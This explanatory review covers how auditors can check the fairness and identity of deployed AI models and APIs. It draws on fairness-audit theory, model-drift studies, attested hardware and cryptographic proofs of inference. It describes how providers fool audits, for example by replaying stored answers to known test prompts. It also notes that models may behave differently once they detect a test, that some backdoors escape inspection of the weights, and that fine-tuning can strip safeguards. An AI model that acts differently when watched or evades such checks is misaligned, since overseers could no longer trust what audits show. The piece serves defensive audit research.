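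Researchers have studied these problems mainly for fairness audits of classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Their usual measure is the demographic parity gap, the approval rate of one group minus that of another. The same arithmetic applies to other differences between two rates, such as the difference in how often a chatbot refuses requests from two kinds of user.

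### Recognising the auditor

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out that regulators currently have to announce an audit in advance, so a provider may not need to detect it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025, in which Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches then looked clean, although Meta had not introduced the systematic checks that might have caught other scam ads.

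A provider that knows the audit queries can hide a small violation by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor submits 200 applications from each group, and the gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing one decision moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a point, so two changed decisions are enough to pass. In general, the provider has to change at least

m = (|d| − ε) · n_min

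answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the permitted gap and n_min is the number of queries from the smaller group.

A provider has several clues to who is sending an API request. Fang and colleagues assume that a dishonest reseller may route a request according to its content, settings, timing or the customer's account. The content alone can be enough, because a provider could spot specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. One-token prompts and requests for random digits, which some of the cheapest tests use, are easy to spot.

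### A new model with the same audited answers

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a provider that answers the audit honestly and switches to another model afterwards. They assume that the new model gives the same answers to the audit queries, because otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by sending them again. The auditor therefore considers every model in the model class that agrees with all the recorded answers, a set called the version space, and works out how much the audited property varies within it. For a property μ, this is the μ-diameter,

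diam = max μ(h) − min μ(h), taken over all h in the version space.

An audit is manipulation-proof if the diameter is at most 2ε, because the midpoint of the range is then within ε of the true value for both the audited model and any replacement in the version space.

Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches some threshold t between 0 and 100. Scores in group A range evenly from 0 to 100, and scores in group B from 0 to 50. For thresholds up to 50, the approval rates are 1 − t/100 and 1 − t/50, so the gap is t/100. The real threshold is 37. The auditor keeps testing the middle of the remaining range:

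| Score tested | Decision | Possible thresholds | Possible gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Approved | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | Rejected | 25 to 50 | 25 to 50 |
| 37.5 | Approved | 25 to 37.5 | 25 to 37.5 |
| 31.25 | Rejected | 31.3 to 37.5 | 31.3 to 37.5 |
| 34.375 | Rejected | 34.4 to 37.5 | 34.4 to 37.5 |

After five queries, the auditor can report a gap of 35.9 points with an error of at most 1.6 points. The lender may move the threshold later, but the gap will stay within that range as long as the five answers stay the same. An auditor who compared the approval rates of random applicants would need about 6,700 applicants from each group for the same precision at 95% confidence.

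This guarantee comes from knowing the form of the rule. Suppose instead that each group has 1,000 applicants and the model class contains every possible set of decisions about them. The auditor tests 100 applicants from each group and finds that the lender approves half of each sample. The lender can still decide the other 1,800 cases either way. If it later approves every untested applicant in A and rejects every one in B, the approval rates become 95% and 5%, and it could also do the reverse. The gap can therefore end up anywhere between −90 and 90 points, although the audit found none. The sample still gives a fair estimate of the gap on the day of the audit, with a margin of about 13 points, but it puts almost no limit on the gap in later models.

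Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that for a class that can fit any answers,

diam = 2 − (s_A + s_B),

where s_A and s_B are the fractions of the two groups that the auditor has tested. In the example this is 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8, the width of the range from −0.9 to 0.9. The formula depends only on how many applicants the auditor tests in each group, not on which ones or on the answers. No strategy for choosing queries can therefore achieve a smaller diameter than random sampling with the same numbers from each group. To match the 3.1 points of the threshold example, the auditor would have to test more than 98% of all applicants.

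The choice of queries can move the range without shrinking it. If the auditor tested 100 applicants whom the lender rejects in group A and 100 whom it approves in group B, the gap could later lie between −100 and 80 points. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) addresses the upper end of this range, proving that a company can always increase the gap by at least (N − Q)/s_max, where N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, Q is the number of queries and s_max is the size of the larger group. For a lender that approves half of each group, this is (1,000 − 200)/1,000, which is also 80 points.

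Real classifiers are less flexible than this worst case. Godinot and colleagues measured the diameter for four common types on three datasets, with audits that covered 10% of the data. More flexible classifiers had larger diameters. On the two larger datasets, the settings that gave the most accurate models were usually not the most flexible, which helps auditors when the provider is honest. But a provider that chose the settings hardest to audit would in most cases have lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

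Language models are far more flexible than these classifiers, and their providers do not even need to retrain them. A router could store the old answers to the auditor's prompts and send everything else to a new model. A fixed set of prompts therefore cannot certify the system's later behaviour unless the auditor has grounds to rule out such arrangements. The theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions on a finite set of inputs, but the router example shows that the problem is at least as bad for generated text. An auditor can still measure the present gap efficiently, and preserving the answers to old prompts does not protect a provider against new ones.

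### Measuring a present gap with fewer queries

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for auditing the fairness of models that give each text a score, such as how toxic a comment is. It measures fairness by the gap between two groups in AUC, here the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. BAFA trains two small substitute models that both roughly reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest gap it can find and one with the smallest. It then queries the audited model with the texts on which the substitutes disagree most, and repeats this until their gaps are close together.

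On comments from news sites, using a model in which the researchers had planted a large bias, BAFA needed 144 queries to bring its average error below 0.02, while stratified random sampling needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1 mini matched biographies to occupations, BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. The difference was much smaller at a looser target of 0.05, with 148 queries against 212. GPT-4.1 mini's real gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

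The two substitutes are the extremes of a version space that contains only small models of a single type, so the range between them does not limit what a provider could do by switching to another kind of system.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method for learning how a model treats members of different groups relative to one another, without reconstructing the model. One version of the method still works if the provider falsifies some answers, as long as each comparison is false with a probability below one half, but a provider that has recognised the auditor could exceed that limit.

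### Updates in good faith

Honest providers could hardly work under a rule that required every audited answer to stay the same. Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a manipulation-proof audit, in Yan and Zhang's sense, needs queries that constrain the model so tightly that no meaningful update could preserve all the answers. They propose instead that the provider tell the auditor which class of models it may switch to, and that the auditor identify the models in that class with the same gap as the audited one. This might suit a lender that plans to replace a linear rule with a decision tree, but a company that retrains a language model every few months could hardly describe the possible results in advance.

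Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how well audit findings about commercial language models hold over time. Each model acted as a venture capital fund. It read a start-up's pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The founders differed only in their university and name, which suggested a gender and one of six origins. With 216 profiles and 25 repetitions of each, auditing one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls. Facchini audited four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six again that October, using 248,400 calls in total.

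After a year, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the host Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Facchini sent GPT-4.1 exactly the same prompts as before. These are some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations:

| Founder's characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
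|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Female | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

A joint test of nine such effects showed that the pattern had changed over the year (p = 0.005), but the evidence for any single change is weaker. The fall in the elite-university effect is significant if every call counts as independent. When the analysis accounts for correlation between answers about the same founder name, no single change remains significant after correction for testing nine effects.

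GPT-4.1's elite-university effect barely changed in the five weeks to October, which suggests its fall over the year was more than noise. But in the same five weeks, the effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol, though the latter change is not significant in the stricter analysis. Facchini repeated each audit only once, so the data cannot show how much a model normally varies between runs.

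The successors of the four original models still favoured founders from elite universities, but in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and for its successor, the gap was 33 points. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported an improvement. In three of the four comparisons, the audits were also a year apart, so the differences may also reflect other changes during that time. The OpenAI models were the only pair Facchini audited on the same day, and the difference between their elite-university gaps is not significant after correction.

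The direction of the finding was much more stable than its size. The elite-university effect was positive in all 16 audits that used the original pitch, and in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch in October. A regulator could have relied on the direction of the effect for the whole period.

The study covers a single task, and Facchini formed the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two rounds of data. The 2025 records also lack the model name that the API returned. Nobody can tell from the outputs whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name.

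Providers decide when such findings expire, often with less notice than they promise. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, with exceptions for safety and compliance. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and didn't explain why. Mistral also gave three months instead of six. Since October 8, 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the change in a changelog but not in the responses. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

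### What auditors can do, and what they must assume

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to catch them. The auditors' methods all depend on something the company cannot see or control.

An auditor can send queries that look like ordinary traffic. The rank-based uniformity test does this with prompts typical of real users, which works only if those prompts are informative enough. Disguise matters more in some audits than in others. A reseller that reroutes test queries defeats a customer's test without improving the service. But a provider that refuses every question about nerve agents, because any of them might come from the regulator, is doing what the regulator wants. The regulator's risk is that the provider blocks only prompts it has seen before, as Meta did with searches, so each audit needs new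 prompts. Test prompts may also need to resemble ordinary use closely enough that the model itself doesn't detect a test, since detection can change its behaviour.

An auditor can also use an account that the provider does not connect with the audit. In their work on oblivious audits, Godinot and colleagues analyse a check of this kind. The auditor obtains independent answers to k of the n official queries, for example through the public API, and compares them with the official answers. If the provider has falsified m answers and fails to recognise each check query with probability q, the auditor catches it with probability

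1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With two falsified answers out of 400 and q = 0.8, five checks have a 2% chance of success and fifty have 18%. The formula assumes that an honest system answers the same query identically each time, but language models often don't. Some developers' terms of service may also forbid such checks.

Their main proposal is meant to force the provider to falsify more answers. The provider labels a larger set of, say, 2,000 applications, and a cryptographic protocol lets the auditor read 400 of the answers without the provider learning which. By their formula, 220 falsified answers would let the provider pass with 95% probability, and five checks would catch this 37% of the time. But that number is sufficient, not the minimum. A provider that accepts an even chance of passing needs to falsify only about ten, the same fraction as two in 400. The protocol also requires the provider's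 cooperation, which an ordinary API customer lacks.

Repeated audits limit how long a change can go unnoticed. If a provider runs a different model on 20% of days, one audit on a random day has a 20% chance of detecting it, and twelve such audits have a 93% chance of detecting it at least once. This assumes that the provider cannot predict the dates or recognise the queries, and that each audit is powerful enough to detect the difference. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. If the provider does not announce changes, cheap tests can detect them.

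Customers' logs contain answers the provider gave before anyone planned to examine them. If nobody has altered the logs and they include requests similar to an auditor's, they can reveal that the provider treats the auditor differently. Each entry should contain the full prompt and the model name the API reported. That name is only the provider's claim, though, and Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the name stayed the same. Auditors can pool their records to get more data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses the risk that a provider uses one of them to submit false results. In its scheme, honest auditors check each participant's new report against that participant's earlier ones.

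An auditor with prior knowledge of the task can detect false answers without a second account. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suppose the auditor has a set of cases with known correct answers. A provider that changes decisions to make two groups look equal will usually get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor rejects any set of answers with too many errors. The auditor must keep the correct answers secret, because a provider that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and plausible. The auditor must also tolerate some honest mistakes. If the provider's real model errs on 10% of 400 cases and the auditor tolerates 15%, the provider can falsify at least 20 answers. With 200 cases from each group, that is enough to hide a gap of ten percentage points. Many requests to language models, such as writing a reference letter for a job applicant, have no correct answer for the auditor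 to compare with.

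## What does access beyond the API add?

A provider can give an auditor more access than the API allows, by choice or because a law requires it. Each kind of access removes a particular uncertainty, and the more revealing kinds cost the provider more money or expose more of what it keeps secret.

### Log-probabilities and shared seeds

The smallest addition a provider can make is to return log-probabilities. They remove most of the sampling noise, so monitoring an endpoint for changes costs an auditor cents a year instead of dollars. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that seven of eleven API services returned them, including OpenAI's, but GPT-6 Astra no longer does. A provider that recognises an audit query can also compute its log-probabilities with the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one.

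A shared random seed removes more of the noise. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a method called Token-DiFR, which uses the way most serving software draws tokens. The software adds a random number g_i, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's logit ℓ_i and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so an auditor with the same weights, prompt and seed can compute which token should have come out. If that token is a and the provider returned b, the score for that position is

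δ = (ℓ_a + T g_a) − (ℓ_b + T g_b).

In the earlier colour prompt, the logits are 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. If the seed gives the random numbers 0.2, 1.3 and 0.4, the totals are 2.2 for "red", 2.3 for "blue" and 0.4 for "yellow", so an honest endpoint returns "blue". If quantization raises the logit of "red" to 2.15, the endpoint returns "red", which scores 0.1. An answer of "yellow" would score 1.9.

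Rounding on an honest server occasionally produces small scores too, although more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. The auditor therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest servers. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens, or a page of text. It was less accurate at detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one model, because the honest comparison set included two types of processor whose results differed slightly.

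Checking against the seed also leaves a dishonest provider little room to cheat, because many answers are plausible under a model's distribution but hardly more than one is right for a given seed, as long as the provider doesn't choose the seed. The method needs a trusted copy of the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden part. Customers can already use it on open models by setting the temperature to 0, where the seed no longer matters. For a closed model, only someone the developer trusts with the weights could run it.

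Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider sends compressed activations along with its answer. With these, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But activations show only that the genuine model has processed the text. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the genuine one and send the resulting activations. This might still save money, because a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

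### Fine-tuning access

A developer can let an auditor fine-tune a model through an API without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning reduces uncertainty about hidden abilities, as it did for Cedar in the UK auditing games, although it can also teach a model new ones. It also shows how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

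A provider that screens customers' training data for harmful material would have to switch off the screening for the auditor, or the auditor could not run the most important experiments.

### Attested hardware

A customer of a closed model who wants to know which weights produced an answer can get evidence from the hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a machine in which the processor encrypts the memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs there. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain how a remote party can check it:

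1. When the software starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. The customer compares the fingerprint with the one published for the software that the provider claims to run.
4. The customer encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machine can read it.

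For the attestation to identify the model, the fingerprint must cover the weights, or the fingerprinted software must check them as it loads them.

Attestation now slows a well-configured system only slightly. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with protection on and off. With protection on, a model of 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. When the software was badly configured, the loss was 30% to 40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they measured the loss of throughput without testing whether the protection holds. On the older H100 chips, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4% to 8%.

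A service that runs on a working TEE can still be breached. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two break-ins from November 2026. At the provider Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker reached an administrative function that had no password and ran malicious code inside the protected machine. The hardware there worked correctly, but the software that the attestation covered was flawed. Volunteer reviewers had noted the missing password in August but missed the two other weaknesses that the attacker combined with it.

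According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and the provider or its hosting company has the chips in its own building. This gives an auditor who distrusts the provider another reason for caution.

Even a perfect attestation shows only which software and weights ran. It would be just as valid for a model that would output instructions for making a nerve agent. It also doesn't cover a filter, router or hidden prompt outside the protected machine.

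### Commitments and proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that ties the provider to them without revealing them. When it later replies to a prompt, it also sends a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights.

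Until recently this was too slow to be practical for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, or a 1,024-token request in about nine seconds of GPU time. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The commitment takes 39 minutes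 to compute and covers about 16 million requests.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for open models that proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents.

| Method | Tested on | Extra cost to the provider | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware, Asad and Grunseid | B200 chips | About 1% to 3% of throughput | Chip makers and the attested software |
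| Attested hardware, *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 chips | 4% to 8% of throughput | Chip makers and the attested software |
| Proof with Sable, Solberg | Three Qwen models | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking program |
| Proof with FlashProve, Pogorelec | Llama 4 Maverick | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking program |

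The two proof systems, FlashProve and Sable, differ in how much of a reply they check and whether they expose the model's weights. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers a single token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect that a provider has cut a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the reply stops. However, its proofs leak enough information about the weights to expose a closed model after about 20,000 proofs, while FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

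Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies from one server to another. This changes the model slightly. Sable's integer model differed from the original in its most likely token at 13.7% of positions in a standard text collection, and FlashProve's differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the integer version, so a regulator would want the safety tests repeated on it.

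The provider could commit to all its replies and then prove only those the auditor picks at random. These proofs would expose any substituted reply they check, without ever flagging a genuine one. If the provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, the formula for partial substitution then gives 29 random proofs a 95% chance of exposing it. At Sable's price, those proofs would cost less than $2. Proving one reply in 1,000 at 72 times the normal cost would add about 7% to the provider's computing bill.

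Other researchers have tried to make each check faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and later reveals only those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. However, the auditor checks only that path and sees the weights on it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a scheme that added less than 1% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model took to answer.

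Commitments help detect a provider that passes an audit and then switches models. If the auditor tested the committed weights, any later reply with a valid proof came from those weights. The proof doesn't show what instructions the provider added before the customer's message, or why a filter blocked a request. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to extend proofs to hidden prompts and reasoning budgets without disclosing them. One such proof, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the fastest version keeps the hidden information private is still missing.

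### Weights and activations

Proofs and attestations identify the system that answered, but they don't help an auditor predict how it will respond to prompts nobody has sent. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the weights for this purpose, because weights allow stronger attacks than the API does.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the probability of a harmful answer. An API customer has to find such changes by trial and error or reuse ones found on another model. Researchers computed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model's weights, then found that they also worked on the closed models. An auditor with the weights can also alter the activations directly to put the model into internal states that no test prompt produced, perhaps including the state that an unknown trigger would cause. If the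 model stays harmless in those states, the auditor has better evidence about its behavior on rare inputs than harmless answers to test prompts provide.

Reading a model's activations can also support a claim that the model lacks a certain behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. With prompts alone, an auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, the auditor would have a stronger reason to expect that the model will never flatter those views.

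These methods are far from conclusive. The testers in the UK auditing games had the weights and still misjudged most of the models. For at least one type of classifier, there are backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can find. A regulator using these methods would still have to test the product with its filters.

Developers fear that auditors could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run experiments on the developer's servers or work at its offices. They compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Remote experiments need some care because certain outputs, such as products of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

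### Training data and documents

A model's history is hard to infer even from its weights, but its developer has records of it. An auditor with the training data can search it for a benchmark's questions or a person's deleted files, instead of guessing from the model's answers whether it was trained on them. Internal test results can include comparisons that only the developer can make, such as the one between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the version Moonshot trained with the security data left in. Casper and colleagues add that auditors can use documents to decide where to look, for example when these show that a company used an unrepresentative group of people to rate a model's answers.

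An auditor who is given a developer's records has to trust that they are complete and are the ones the developer used. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) proposes cryptographic receipts for this. A receipt made during training ties the data to the model, and each prediction adds to it. If someone later questions a prediction, the developer can't substitute cleaner data without failing a check against the receipt. The scheme has to be in place before training, so it can't authenticate the records of existing models.

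Proofs of training are also in development. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the covered operations for one 512-token passage took 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Since developers train large models on trillions of tokens, an auditor could check only a tiny sample this way.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that API access is too little for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, answered their criticisms of black-box audits one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Her main argument is that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, while the engineers who will fix it should find out where. She thinks an auditor who was paid for the repairs would have an incentive to find problems that are easy to fix. She also doesn't care how an algorithm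 reasons if it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

Auditors can answer many questions about outcomes without access to a model's weights. For example, they can determine whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men from a complete record of the company's past decisions, whatever the tool's reasoning. They might learn less by studying the weights instead. Similarly, a customer can judge whether a model summarises contracts well by checking its summaries.

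But O'Neil has access beyond the API. She works with historical data that companies supply or that a regulator obliges them to hand over, and she says this is why her audits don't depend on invented test cases. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, records of how a deployed system treated people would count as outside-the-box access. An auditor who can only send prompts has no such records and has to choose inputs by judgement, which Casper and colleagues object to.

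Auditors also can't use historical data to learn how a model would behave in situations that haven't occurred. A log of ordinary conversations may contain no serious attempt to make a nerve agent. It also doesn't show what the same weights would do without their filter, or reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used. Casper and colleagues are right that an auditor needs more access to answer these questions. They are also right that no finite number of queries can guarantee a system's behaviour without further assumptions, though with today's tools an auditor who has the weights needs assumptions as well.

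Both sides consider black-box explanations of an algorithm's decisions unreliable. O'Neil concludes that auditors should stop asking for explanations and measure harm, while Casper and colleagues point out that some laws entitle people to an explanation. An audit of outcomes alone can't satisfy such a law.

### Law and current practice

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission's AI Office some of this access to general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that material is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. A provider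 that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers apply from August 2, 2026.

Article 92 therefore goes beyond the API, but it doesn't name weights, activations or fine-tuning, and a provider could dispute how far the "other means" extend. The power belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so it gives customers and independent researchers no right of access.

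Outside evaluators mostly depend on what developers offer. Since Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, some have received more than API access and a few documents. In 2025, OpenAI said it had given the UK's AI Security Institute versions of its models with fewer safeguards, and had switched off individual protections, so that the institute could test OpenAI's defences against biological misuse. This lets an evaluator measure the model and its filters separately. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, reported the same year that it had received GPT-5 several weeks before release. OpenAI also showed METR some of the model's raw reasoning and answered a list of questions about its training, but reviewed METR's report before publication.

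Access beyond the API doesn't tell an evaluator what happens after the model is released. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one being served. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference on attested hardware. If a developer let evaluators test an attested system and then showed customers the same fingerprint, an evaluator could confirm the match for a few per cent of the computing cost.
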